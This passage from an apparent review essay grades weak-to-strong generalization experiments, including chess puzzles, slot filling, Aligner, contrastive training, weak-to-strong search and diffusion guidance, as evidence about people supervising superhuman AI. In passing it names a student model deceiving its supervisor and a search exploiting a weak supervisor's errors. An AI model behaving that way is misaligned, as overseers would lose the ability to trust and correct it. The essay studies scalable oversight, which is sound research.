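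The first check, on the claim, has its own grading rule. A paper passes if it states what the experiment represents and names differences from human oversight that could undermine the comparison. It partially passes if it presents the work as relevant to superhuman oversight but names no such differences. It fails if its setup contradicts the claim.

### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues ran the original generative experiment. Each prompt lists the moves that led to a chess puzzle position, and the model has to write the next move. In one easy puzzle, rated 695, Black gives up the queen for a rook and mates on the following move.

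The researchers trained a small model on the correct first moves of 50,000 puzzles. The small model then labeled another 50,000 puzzles with its most likely moves, and a larger model trained on those labels for five passes. They tested both models on 5,000 more puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

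Small gaps had worked better than large ones, so the researchers tried crossing a large gap in three steps. The supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, which then labelled 50,000 new puzzles to train a still larger one. That model did the same for the final student. Accuracy had levelled off as the gap widened under plain fine-tuning, but it kept rising with the two intermediate models. The chain as a whole used three times as many puzzles, but the final student trained on no more than before, so extra data for that student doesn't explain the gain.

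The paper passes the check on its claim because it lists the main differences between its setup and superhuman oversight, calls its methods proofs of concept, and warns that bootstrapping alone will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

Some pairs fail the comparison with the starting student, because some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training than before. Burns and colleagues report this problem only for much weaker supervisors, so pairs closer in ability probably pass.

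The chess experiment partially passes the criterion on where the task information comes from. Chess meets this criterion better than most language tasks because the prompt contains no instructions. A pretrained model would continue it with the move a player was likely to make, and only the supervisor's labels indicate that the task is to find the best move. Training also ran for a fixed length, so nobody used correct answers to decide when to stop. But the researchers did check results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, and they held out only the largest of the chess models. They also ran no control without a supervisor. Shuffling the labels would not work well as a control, since most of the shuffled moves would be illegal. It would be better to train the student on the moves it already preferred.

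The pretraining data are unusually well documented. The chess games in the pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher, and they recorded the moves people played, which were not always the best ones. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1800 has a 99.8% chance of solving the puzzle rated 695 and about a 7% chance of solving one rated 2253, another of the paper's examples. (These figures are rough because puzzle ratings and game ratings are not quite on the same scale.) The players were therefore more than skilled enough for the easy puzzles. We can't tell whether they were skilled enough for the hard ones, because 1800 was the minimum and much stronger players may have been included. The experiment therefore only partly meets the criterion. Researchers could improve it by reporting PGR only on puzzles that the best players in the data usually miss.

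The same filter affects the check on errors, because leaving out games between weaker players removed most examples of bad chess. The student therefore had less practice at predicting a weak player's mistakes than a superhuman model will probably have at predicting human ones. The small models' mistakes were systematic enough for students to copy some of them, but nobody compared those mistakes with human ones, so this is also a partial pass. Researchers could easily make the comparison in chess by using the moves of players rated 1000 as labels.

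The experiment used the supervisor only to propose chess moves and did not test whether it could identify better ones. A model that fails to find a queen sacrifice might still rate it above its own move when shown both. The experiment earns a partial pass because it shows that the supervisor's accuracy at solving puzzles was below the student's ceiling.

Even where the experiment fails the criteria, it shows that weak supervision can leave a capable model worse off than no supervision. The damage depends on how far apart the two models are in capability, and intermediate models can reduce it, at least in chess.

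### Slot filling with several supervisors

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses several weak models at once, to represent people with different opinions. In its generation task, slot filling, the model reads a request to a home assistant, such as "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", and writes a short record stating that the time is "3 and 45 pm". Each request has a correct record, and the score gives partial credit for near misses. So although the model generates text, the task is much closer to one with fixed labels than to writing a story.

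Five supervisor models, each with about one billion parameters, learned the task from 2,000 requests and then wrote records for 2,000 more. The student, Llama-2-7B, trained on those records and on the supervisors' confidence in each word.

Passing on that confidence is complicated because the models split words into different pieces. Suppose a supervisor gives a word a probability of 64%, and the student splits the word into two pieces, to which it gives probabilities of 90% and 50%. The method changes these to about 84% and 77%, so that their product is still 64%. It then spreads the remaining probability over other pieces of text in proportion to the student's own predictions. The method is "Bayesian" in that the student learns to predict a distribution over the opinions labellers might hold, instead of only their average.

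The supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680, the student 0.721 and the ceiling 0.748. The paper gives a PGR of 0.67, averaged over the five supervisors. Against the best supervisor alone, it is

$$\frac{0.721 - 0.680}{0.748 - 0.680} = 0.60$$

The student's score had a standard deviation of 0.013 over three training runs, so its lead of 0.041 over the best supervisor is reliable. A simpler method, training on all five supervisors' records with an ordinary loss, scored 0.716 ± 0.010, which is too close for the student's lead over it to be reliable. Students with only one supervisor did much worse, and the one trained by TinyLlama scored 0.667, below TinyLlama's own 0.676. The results on this task therefore support using several supervisors much more clearly than they support the Bayesian method.

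The comparison leaves out the student's score before training, so the paper gets a partial pass on the improvement criterion. That score could have been fairly high, because the prompt names every type of slot and specifies the answer format.

Correct answers also influenced the student's training in two ways. The researchers used correct answers to choose the ceiling model's training settings, then reused those settings for the weakly supervised student. They also gave the supervisors unequal weights "based on the performance of different weak models". These weights follow how well each supervisor's student did in the single-supervisor runs with the added confidence loss, which can be measured only with correct answers. They don't follow the supervisors' own scores, since BLOOM, the worst of the five, has a weight of 0.3, while TinyLlama, the second best, has 0.1. The student still scored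 0.715 with equal weights, so the unequal weights account for little of its lead. The paper partially passes the check on information sources.

The student's own predictions also contributed to the result. When the student trained on the supervisors' words as if they were certain, it scored 0.656 and PGR was negative. Adding the supervisors' confidence raised the score to 0.704, and spreading the remaining probability according to the student's predictions raised it to 0.721. The single-source requirement allows this because the student may draw on its existing knowledge.

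Using five supervisors probably makes their errors less like those of human overseers. The five models often disagreed, so many of their mistakes cancelled out. People supervising a superhuman AI might all misunderstand the same thing, and then adding more people would not help. The paper treats disagreement as a stand-in for differences of opinion, but slot filling has correct answers, and most disagreement is error. Nobody compared the models' mistakes with people's, so the experiment partly meets this criterion.

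A supervisor's score for writing records can be a poor guide to how well it judges them, as one side result shows. In a baseline method, the supervisors each proposed several records, then scored all the proposals to choose one for the student to learn from. The student scored 0.706 when TinyLlama only proposed records but 0.671 when it also helped with the scoring, even though TinyLlama was the second-best supervisor at writing records. The paper gets only a partial pass on this criterion because it doesn't report the student's improvement separately for what the supervisors could and couldn't judge.

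It also partly meets the criterion for its claim. It presents the method as promising for aligning superhuman AI, but it lists only the small number of supervisors and tasks as limitations, not the differences between small models and people. It does establish that a student can combine several flawed sources of labels and outperform the best of them.

### Corrections written by a small model

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model to correct a large model's answers. The small model reads the question and the large model's answer, then writes a corrected version. The large model never changes. *Aligner* trains correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applies each one to 11 other models, including GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved GPT-4's answers by 17.5% on the paper's measure of helpfulness and 26.9% on harmlessness.

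Ji and colleagues describe these results, in which a small model appears to improve a much stronger one, as weak-to-strong generalization. But the corrector had learned from revisions that GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators made to several smaller models' answers so that they would be more helpful, harmless and honest.

Supervisors in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments also learn from correct labels, and Ansh's rule allows this, but here GPT-4 was both a source of the corrections and one of the models being corrected. The small model may partly have been returning GPT-4's own judgment to it. The paper supports this suspicion with a comparison in which GPT-4 critiqued and revised its own answers without the corrector. Helpfulness rose by 26.6%, more than it did with the corrector. Harmlessness rose by only 15.3%, so the corrector did contribute something there, but it could have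 learned that from the human annotators or from Llama2-70B-Chat. Most of the large models had also been tuned to follow instructions before the experiment.

As evidence about weak supervision, *Aligner* fails the check on information sources. It also fails the check on its claim, because a corrector trained on GPT-4's corrections can't represent a person who has nothing stronger to learn from.

The main results don't involve a trained student, but a later experiment does. In each of three rounds, the researchers had correctors rewrite the answers of Alpaca2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it to prefer the corrected answers to its own. Helpfulness rose in every round and safety also improved, while ordinary preference training improved only helpfulness. This is a sensible way to produce training data, but two of the three corrector sizes were at least as large as the student,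 so it is hard to call the student the stronger model.

Neither experiment compares the improved answers with what the corrector would have written by itself, so we don't know whether either system outperformed its supervisor. Neither measures how well the corrector can tell good answers from bad ones, though Ji and colleagues found a hint that it can. In the corrector's internal activations, the early layers seem to determine how much to change based on the quality of the original answer. If so, the corrector was working on answers it could already judge, which is the situation that ordinary RLHF handles well.

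*Aligner* shows that a small model can learn to make useful corrections and apply them to models it never saw in training. That is valuable to a developer who can't retrain a large model. The experiment would be a better test of oversight if the training corrections came only from people or models weaker than every model being corrected.

### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* trains a student to write chat responses and reports the student's starting score alongside the results. The supervisor is a 3-billion-parameter chat model, and the student has 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both have already been tuned to follow instructions.

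The researchers first improved the supervisor. It wrote five responses to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them, and the supervisor trained to prefer the best to the worst. The paper calls this aligning the supervisor. The obvious next step is to have the aligned supervisor write responses for the student to copy, but this barely worked. The paper's method makes better use of the supervisor by comparing it with its earlier self. To choose each word (or part of a word), it calculates

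$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \alpha\,\log p_{\text{after}}$$

where the two probabilities come from the supervisor after and before alignment. Suppose alignment raised the probability of one word from 10% to 30% and left another at 40%. Ordinary generation would favour the second. With α at 0.5, the first word scores −0.05 and the second −0.46, so the method picks the first. This exaggerates whatever the supervisor learned from the reward model. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only words that the aligned supervisor finds at least a tenth as likely as its favourite.

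The student first trains to imitate these responses, then to prefer them to its own. Each score below is the average of four win rates from two instruction-following benchmarks, in which GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model.

| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor before alignment | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Supervisor after alignment | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Starting student | 35.2 | 26.5 |
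| Student trained on the unaligned supervisor's responses | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Student trained on the aligned supervisor's responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Student after the first contrastive stage | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Student after both contrastive stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

(The paper gives the aligned Llama supervisor an average of 29.6, but its four scores average 31.3.)

Copying the unaligned supervisor fails the check on improvement because both students lost about 12 points. Copying the aligned supervisor also fails, because the Qwen student gained only 0.7 points and ended at 35.9, which is 1.9 below the model that taught it. Comparing that score with the unaligned supervisor's 22.8 would wrongly suggest that the student had far outperformed its supervisor.

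The contrastive method passes, because after both stages the Qwen student was 17.5 points above its starting score and 14.9 above the aligned supervisor. The real supervisor is arguably the contrastive procedure, which may produce better responses than the aligned model normally does. The nearest estimate of its quality is the 45.5 that the 3-billion-parameter model scored after training on its own contrastive responses, and the student's 52.7 is well above that too. But the paper has no ceiling, so we don't know how much of the student's ability remained unused. A suitable ceiling would be the score of the same student trained directly on the reward model's preferences between the student's own responses.

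A supervisor from a different model family worked about as well, so the result doesn't depend on the two models coming from the same developer. Llama supervising Qwen gave 51.7, and Qwen supervising Llama gave 42.8.

The paper partially meets the criterion on information sources. The two versions of the supervisor produced very different students, which shows that what the supervisor had learned mattered. However, the supervisor had learned from a reward model larger than the Qwen student, whereas human overseers of a superhuman AI could not get their preferences from a model stronger than the AI. The students had also been tuned to follow instructions, so they had already learned roughly what a good response looks like, and the paper has no control that runs the same training without the supervisor.

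The researchers took more care with outside information when they tested WSPO, an earlier method that trains the student to reproduce the change that alignment made in the supervisor. WSPO originally learned from responses that came from elsewhere. To make the comparison fair, they replaced these with the supervisor's own responses, and acknowledged that this made WSPO perform worse. With that change, WSPO lowered the Qwen student's score from 35.2 to 25.6. Without a run of the original version, we can't say how much of WSPO's earlier success came from the outside responses, but anyone who cites it as a weak-to-strong result should find out.

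The evaluation is the strongest part of the paper. The researchers repeated it with GPT-5 as the judge and had people rate 10% of the responses, and the contrastive method came first each time. Length explains some but not all of the gain. On one benchmark, the Qwen student's raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, and its length-corrected win rate rose by 10.7. The paper's examples also show a difference in style: when asked "Who wears short shorts?", the original Llama student gave a one-line joke, and the trained student gave a long list of possible answers.

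The paper only partly passes the check on judging, which requires more than a trustworthy judge. The second training stage assumes that the supervisor's contrastive response is always better than the student's own. The paper argues that the contrastive response should score higher on the supervisor's implicit reward, which is calculated from how much more likely alignment made that response. But this shows only that the supervisor would prefer the response. Nobody measured how often it was actually better, or whether the student improved on prompts where the supervisor could not tell which response was better.

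The claim also passes in part. The paper presents weak-to-strong training as a solution for when models surpass experts and human supervision is no longer sufficient, but the limitations it discusses concern compute and engineering. Its results do show that a small model can pass on a preference to a larger model that already writes better responses, provided that the larger model learns from how the small one changed. They also show that plain copying can harm performance outside the task. The Qwen student's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 80.4% to 75.3% after it copied its supervisor, but only to 80.2% with the contrastive method.

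### Selecting which weak labels to use

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests only yes-or-no questions, so its results are not direct evidence about generation. It is still worth grading because its method could also be applied to generated answers. A student with 14 billion parameters estimates the probability that it can answer each question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

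On science questions, the GPT-2 supervisor was 64.7% accurate. The student reached 77.9% with plain fine-tuning and 83.3% with selection, against a ceiling of 93.4%. On reading-comprehension questions from BoolQ, the gain was much smaller, from 65.9% to 68.6%, with a ceiling of 89.9%. These comparisons don't include the student's accuracy before training, so the paper partially meets the improvement criterion.

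The student learned to make these estimates from the correct ARC answers, and one experiment in the paper comes close to measuring how much those answers helped. With a stronger supervisor, plain fine-tuning reached 88.1% on the science questions and the full method reached 90.6%. A student that learned from ARC but did not use its estimates to choose labels reached 90.0%, so three-quarters of the gain appeared without selection. Differences this small are uncertain on a test of about 1,000 questions, but they suggest that selection added little. On CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions, only about a third of the gain appeared without selection. The paper partly passes the check on information sources, because some of the effect of the ARC answers has been measured.

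The more serious concern for superhuman oversight is whether the student can still tell what it knows on harder tasks. The paper measured this with AUROC, where 50% is chance. After training on ARC, the student's estimates scored 89% on the science questions but only 48% on grade-school mathematics. Training on mathematics questions raised the mathematics score to 69%, so better-than-chance estimates were possible. A student that relied on its ARC-trained estimates for mathematics would have no useful way to decide when to ignore its supervisor.

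The paper passes the check on its claim because it acknowledges that its strong and weak models differ only in size, while future models may also differ in reasoning and planning, and that a student might deceive its supervisor. It partially passes the remaining checks, since its supervisors were better than chance overall and nobody tested the student separately on questions where the supervisors did no better than chance.

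### Training on critiques or with a verifier

Some newer methods give the weak model a more limited role. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only writes critiques. The strong model revises its answer after reading a critique, then trains to give similar answers without one. The argument is that a critic only needs to suggest a useful direction without misleading the strong model, which may be possible even when the critic can't judge the whole answer. During training, the strong model improved on a test of following instructions and on difficult science questions.

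This design is promising for oversight because people often notice one flaw in work they could not evaluate as a whole. But the method keeps only high-quality critiques, so whether it meets the requirement on information sources depends on how it selects them. A filter that uses the supervisor or the student would meet the requirement, but one that checks whether the revised answer is correct would not. The experiment would also be more informative if it measured how often the weak model recognizes an improved answer, since a critic that can do this could supervise in the ordinary way.

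*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) more clearly uses a second source of information. According to Liang and colleagues, its student learns by reinforcement learning from a verifier that checks its answers, and the weak model only changes how strongly the student learns from each answer. This could make training more efficient, but people overseeing a superhuman model would have no such verifier, so the method can't test weak supervision alone, however much the student improves.

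Liang and colleagues also describe W2S-OPD, which needs no verifier for its training signal. It adds the difference between two weak models' predictions to the student's predictions and trains the student to reproduce the result. This is closer to the contrastive method, and the same questions apply, especially how the two weak models came to differ.

### The verdicts together

The table grades only the experiments described in enough detail above. "Not shown" means that the comparisons needed for a verdict are missing. The leakage column is uniform because, apart from the chess games, little is known about what these students saw in pretraining, and the benchmarks test for responses at a level that people can reach. The errors column is uniform because none of the experiments compares its supervisors' mistakes with human ones. Ye and colleagues came closest to doing so for generated answers,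 by using both people and small models as supervisors.

The amount of training can also affect whether a student outperforms its supervisor. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained larger language models to reproduce smaller ones' predictions and found that the student outperformed its teacher only when training data were limited. With enough data, the student's performance fell back to the teacher's level. The slot-filling student trained on only 2,000 weakly labelled requests and the chess students on 50,000 puzzles, so their advantage over their supervisors might disappear with much longer training.

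| Experiment | Claim | Improvement | Information source | Leakage | Errors | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues | Pass | Fail for some much weaker supervisors, probable pass for closer ones | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Slot filling, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
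| Corrected answers, Ji and colleagues | Fail | Not shown | Fail | Partial | Partial | Not shown |
| Copying the supervisor's responses, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Partial | Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Contrastive method, same paper | Partial | Pass | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Yes-or-no questions, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Pass | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

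## The criteria applied to papers that use a weak model during generation

A small model can also influence a large one while the large one generates an answer. The large model's weights stay frozen, so the influence lasts only for that answer. Researchers usually do this to get better samples or to save compute, since tuning a 3-billion-parameter model takes far less than tuning a 70-billion-parameter one. Both are good reasons, and the criteria matter only when someone treats the result as evidence about supervising superhuman AI.

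In these papers, the unaided large model corresponds to the starting student, and the large and weak models working together correspond to the student after weak supervision. The ceiling is the large model after the same tuning that the weak model received. The checks on errors and judging depend on what the weak model does. In the papers below, it chooses among the large model's continuations, writes the opening of the answer, or provides an example of what to avoid.

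### Choosing among continuations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use two copies of a small model, one tuned on preferences and one not. They score a piece of text by how much the tuning raised its probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer so far. For a model tuned in the standard way, this difference equals the reward it was tuned on, apart from a scaling factor and a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The difference can also be used to score unfinished answers, so the search can drop bad ones early.

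Suppose the search is keeping two partial answers, A and B. In one step, the large model writes two continuations of each, perhaps 30 tokens long, and the small models score all four results:

| Partial answer | Log-probability, tuned | Log-probability, untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | −60 | −64 | 4 |
| A, second continuation | −55 | −54 | −1 |
| B, first continuation | −70 | −77 | 7 |
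| B, second continuation | −66 | −68 | 2 |

The search keeps the two continuations with the highest scores, 7 and 4, and repeats the step until the answers are complete. It drops A's second continuation because tuning made that text less likely, even though the tuned model assigns it the highest probability. The small models only choose among continuations written entirely by the large model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length. The small models were Zephyr and Tulu, each with 7 billion parameters. The table shows their results with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

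| Small model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Best of 4 complete answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 13.20 | 34.42 | 36.60 | 37.92 |
| Tulu | 9.46 | 34.42 | 35.96 | 39.09 |

The combination clearly beats the small model. Its lead over the unaided large model is less certain, because the standard error of a difference on 805 prompts is about 2.4 points if the two scores are independent. But search improved on the large model in all ten pairings of two small models with five large ones, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. (In one of these, Llama-2-7b-chat started below Zephyr, so the guidance was not weak-to-strong.)

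Search also uses more compute than ordinary generation, so the experiment needs a control that spends the extra compute without a small model. Zhou and colleagues ran this control by guiding the search with the large model's own probabilities, and it scored 34.91. The small models therefore account for about 3 of the 3.5 points gained with Zephyr. A control with shuffled scores is unnecessary, since choosing continuations at random amounts to ordinary sampling from the large model.

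The experiment meets the criterion on information sources less well. Zephyr and Tulu were both trained on preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated other models' responses. GPT-4-turbo then judged the results, so the small models may have passed on the judge's preferences. As in the contrastive experiment, the small models' preferences came from another model, and the large models had already been instruction-tuned. The experiment also has no ceiling, because Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce the small models' training on the large ones.

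Their summarization experiment is much cleaner. As in the design of Burns and colleagues, a reward model served as the ground truth. It labelled the preferences used to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and later graded the summaries. The large models were base models with two example summaries in the prompt, and the search used the same settings for all of them. All but one were already better at summarizing than the tuned GPT-2. With GPT-2's guidance they improved, nearly matching the same models tuned directly on the preferences. The experiment passes the checks on improvement and information sources, which few of the papers with trained students passed.

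Since the small models compare the large model's outputs, the check on judging applies in full. Nobody measured how often they chose the better continuation, or whether the large model improved on prompts where they were guessing. Another task was to continue film reviews positively. Given the opening "While I don't consider myself", a larger GPT-2 without search wrote about a horror book and got a reward of 1.96. With search, it wrote "a huge fan of the series, I do like to see it" and got 5.19. A small model can tell an enthusiastic review from a lukewarm one, so this task resembles ordinary RLHF more than superhuman oversight.

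The check on errors needs a different measurement. A frozen model can't learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes, but a search, like reinforcement learning, can exploit them, and the problem gets worse as the search considers more continuations. Zhou and colleagues warn about this. An experimenter should therefore report how the true score changes as the number of continuations grows.

Zhou and colleagues describe their method both as a way to save compute and as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization. The results support both descriptions, and they do not claim that people could steer a superhuman model this way. Choosing by hand would be laborious, because a 600-token answer takes 20 steps at these settings and someone would have to compare 80 fragments. A small model trained on people's preferences could choose for them. It could also supply a training signal. In a preliminary experiment,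 Zhou and colleagues used the same score as a reward to train two larger models, and both came to write more positive reviews than the tuned GPT-2 did. Because that experiment trains a student, all six checks would apply to it unchanged.

Other papers on guiding a frozen language model differ in what they claim. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a small model to evaluate a large model's possible next words, and gives flexibility and lower latency as the reasons. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) calls guidance by small models an effective approach to "scalable oversight", citing Burns and colleagues. This much stronger claim would need evidence that the guidance works where the small model can't judge the outputs.

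Results with one small model may not hold for another. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) examines a method in which the small model supplies the next word only when the large model has low confidence in its own choice. Performance varied greatly with the small model used, and some pairs did worse than the large model alone. Success with one pair is therefore weak evidence for such a method.

### Writing the opening

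*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small model begins the answer and a large base model finishes it. A base model can continue a question in many ways, and a good answer is often not the likeliest. In preliminary tests, base models ranked the openings of good answers only in the middle among openings they had generated themselves. After a good opening, though, the rest of the answer was much easier for a base model to predict.

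The small model first drafts up to 512 tokens. The large model then works out what probability it would have given each token, and takes over once the geometric mean of six successive probabilities reaches 0.8:

$$(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6)^{1/6} \ge 0.8$$

If the six probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.75, the mean is 0.82, so the large model discards the rest of the draft and continues from there.

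The small model, Pilot-3B, has 3 billion parameters. These are the length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Large model | Alone | With a prompt of good examples | With Pilot-3B's openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.45 | 7.79 | 20.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.48 | 9.82 | 23.65 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.33 | 9.00 | 23.32 |

The gains are large, but comparing against the first column exaggerates them, because these are base models that had not been tuned to answer questions. The second column is a fairer starting score. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-70B scored 34.42 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so a good opening elicits only part of what the model can do.

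The comparison of methods also leaves out Pilot-3B working alone. Its score appears only in a separate chart showing the effect of its training. This omission matters more here than it would for search, because the small model writes part of the answer. In 57 of 100 sampled answers, the large model took over partway through the detailed answer. Stricter thresholds, which let Pilot-3B write more, raised the AlpacaEval score considerably. Song and colleagues say that Pilot-3B could not do as well on its own, but readers need the two scores side by side to see how much the large model added.

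On grade-school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-2B solved 33.59% alone and 39.12% with Pilot-3B's openings, while Pilot-3B solved 77.26% alone. The omission would make this pairing look like a modest success, although Pilot-3B was the more capable model and handing over to Gemma-2-2B lost about half of the correct answers.

The method fails the check on information sources. Song and colleagues trained Pilot-3B on responses to 31,398 prompts. The responses came from tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B and from an earlier version of Pilot-3B, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better ones. Pilot-3B then guided the base versions of both larger models, among others, so its openings may have contained information about how their tuned versions would begin a response.

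The check on judging doesn't apply, because the small model never evaluates anything. If anything, the large model evaluates the small one, by determining when the draft is predictable enough to continue. A person could write the opening of a superhuman AI's answer this way, but that wouldn't protect them against mistakes later in the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which US state produces the most peaches. The two models together correctly answered California, while two other methods answered Georgia, but they then listed Bartlett, a pear, among the leading peach varieties.

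None of this counts against the method's stated purpose of aligning large models with little compute. A developer can tune one small model and use it with several large ones, and generation takes 0.84 to 1.03 times the usual time per token. Song and colleagues make no claim about superhuman oversight and do not cite Burns and colleagues.

### Pushing an image away from a worse one

Diffusion models make an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. At every step, the model estimates how the image should change. Guidance methods compare a better estimate with a worse one and exaggerate the difference. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) gives the general formula:

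$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_{\text{weak}} + w\,(v_{\text{strong}} - v_{\text{weak}})$$

Suppose the better estimate would brighten a pixel by 5 units and the worse one by 3. With w = 2, the guided change is 3 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 7 units, which is more than either estimate. With w = 1, the guided change is 5 units, the same as the better estimate.

The worse estimate can come from a smaller or less-trained model, from the same model with some of its layers switched off, or from the same model without the prompt. The last method, classifier-free guidance, is standard in image generators and uses no weak model. In the paper's tests, the estimate made without the prompt helped most in the early steps, when the image was mostly noise, and an inferior model's estimate helped most in the later steps, which settle the details. Segmented guidance therefore starts with the estimate made without the prompt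 and later switches to the inferior model's.

Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection*, get a similar effect with a round trip. The strong model removes some noise, and the weak model then runs the step in reverse, putting back the noise that it would have removed. What remains is the difference between them:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \sigma^{2t}\Delta t\,\big(\nabla \log p^{\text{strong}}_t(x_t) - \nabla \log p^{\text{weak}}_t(x_t)\big)$$

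In this equation, x is the noisy image and σ²ᵗΔt sets the step size. Each ∇ log p is the direction of change that would make the image more probable under that model. In the pixel example, the strong model adds 5 units and the weak model subtracts 3, leaving 2. The strong model's normal step then adds about 5 more, for a total of roughly 7, as before.

Both methods rely on the assumption that the strong model differs from an ideal model in roughly the way the weak model differs from the strong one. Bai and colleagues tested this by training models on small images for 100, 300 and 500 passes through the data and treating the 500-pass model as ideal. The two differences pointed in broadly the same direction, less than 90 degrees apart, at every step.

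Another experiment makes the assumption easier to see. They trained a strong model on 5,000 pictures of horses and 2,500 of cars, and a weak model on the same number of horses but only 500 cars. Exaggerating the difference between the two models increased the share of cars in the generated pictures until cars and horses were almost equally common. This is an improvement if the goal is equal numbers, but it would make the results worse if the goal were two horses for every car, as in the strong model's training data.

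The method also exaggerates unwanted differences. In a test on video, the strong model scored 13% on a measure of movement in its videos, compared with 45% for the weak model. The combination scored 8%, although it improved on the strong model in consistency and appearance.

### Supervisor or contrast

It isn't obvious that the weak model in these image methods supervises anything. One could argue that it does, because it gives the strong model an example of what to avoid, much as a teacher might show a student a bad essay. Without that example, the strong model would have kept drawing too few cars.

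But the teacher also has to say that the essay is bad. In the image methods, the researcher supplies that judgment by choosing which model to subtract. When Bai and colleagues reversed the roles of the two models, the images got worse. The weak model's estimates don't indicate which images are better, and they would be the same in either role. The choice of roles is a single binary decision, but the result depends on it, as with the probe that could read true as false.

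A simple way to test whether the weak model acts as a supervisor or a contrast is to improve it. Burns and colleagues' students generally did better with better supervisors. When the weak model serves as a contrast, improving it shrinks the difference between it and the strong model, and the benefit disappears along with that difference. If the weak model becomes better than the strong one, the method does harm. Bai and colleagues observed these effects of a contrast model by varying the weak model's settings.

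If a person took the weak model's place, a superhuman AI would compare its own plan with the person's and then move further away from the person's plan. The resulting plan might be better, but nothing in the procedure would keep it close to what the person wanted.

The corresponding technique for text is contrastive decoding, which contrasts a large model's predictions with those of a small "amateur" model. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the large model's own earlier predictions as the amateur instead. Since part of the strong model can replace the weak one, contrastive decoding does not depend on weak supervision.

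Weak-to-strong search also subtracts one model from another, but its small pair acts as a supervisor. The tuned small model determines the direction of change, and the untuned one is the baseline. At least in the summarization experiment, the tuned model learned that direction from preferences that the large model was never trained on. In the image pairs, by contrast, the strong model already has the quality the method exaggerates. One of Bai and colleagues' pairs, for example, consists of a standard image generator and a version fine-tuned to produce pictures people like better.

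Contrast could still be useful with very capable models. Developers could subtract a smaller model from a larger one in the same family, using size to judge which was better. This might make the larger model more capable, but it would exaggerate every difference between the two, including any that people couldn't evaluate, so the resulting model would need more oversight.

Some researchers apply the contrast during training instead. The segmented guidance paper adds the difference between the strong and weak estimates to the training target. This lowered a small model's score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, from 31.22 to 4.58, compared with 6.02 for ordinary guidance during generation. *SWIFT* (2026) also learns such a correction during training and then discards the weak model. The student trained in the segmented guidance experiments still learns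 from real images, so the weak model isn't its source of correct answers.

### How image scores can mislead

Researchers often score generated images with models that predict human preferences. *Guidance Matters* (2026), which Xie also co-authored, shows that most of these models favour strong guidance even when it damages the image. Strong guidance produces vivid colours, which people tend to like. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", raising the strength of ordinary guidance from 5.5 to 20 increased the score from one of these models, HPS v2, from 31.45 to 32.60, although the image's quality had begun to decline.

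A new method can therefore score well just because it strengthens guidance indirectly. To detect this, the paper splits a method's change to the image into two parts. One lies along the direction of ordinary guidance, meaning the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, and the other is at right angles to it. The first part gives an effective guidance strength:

$$\omega_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\lVert \text{part along the guidance direction} \rVert}{\lVert \text{estimate with prompt} - \text{estimate without prompt} \rVert}$$

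A fair test compares a method with ordinary guidance at the same effective strength. If a method's effective strength is 13.5, comparing it with ordinary guidance at 5.5 gives it an unfair advantage.

The paper applied this correction to eight methods. The table shows how often three of them scored higher than ordinary guidance on HPS v2 across 100 prompts.

| Method | Effective strength | Wins against strength 5.5 | Wins at matched strength |
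|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% | 74% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% | 68% |
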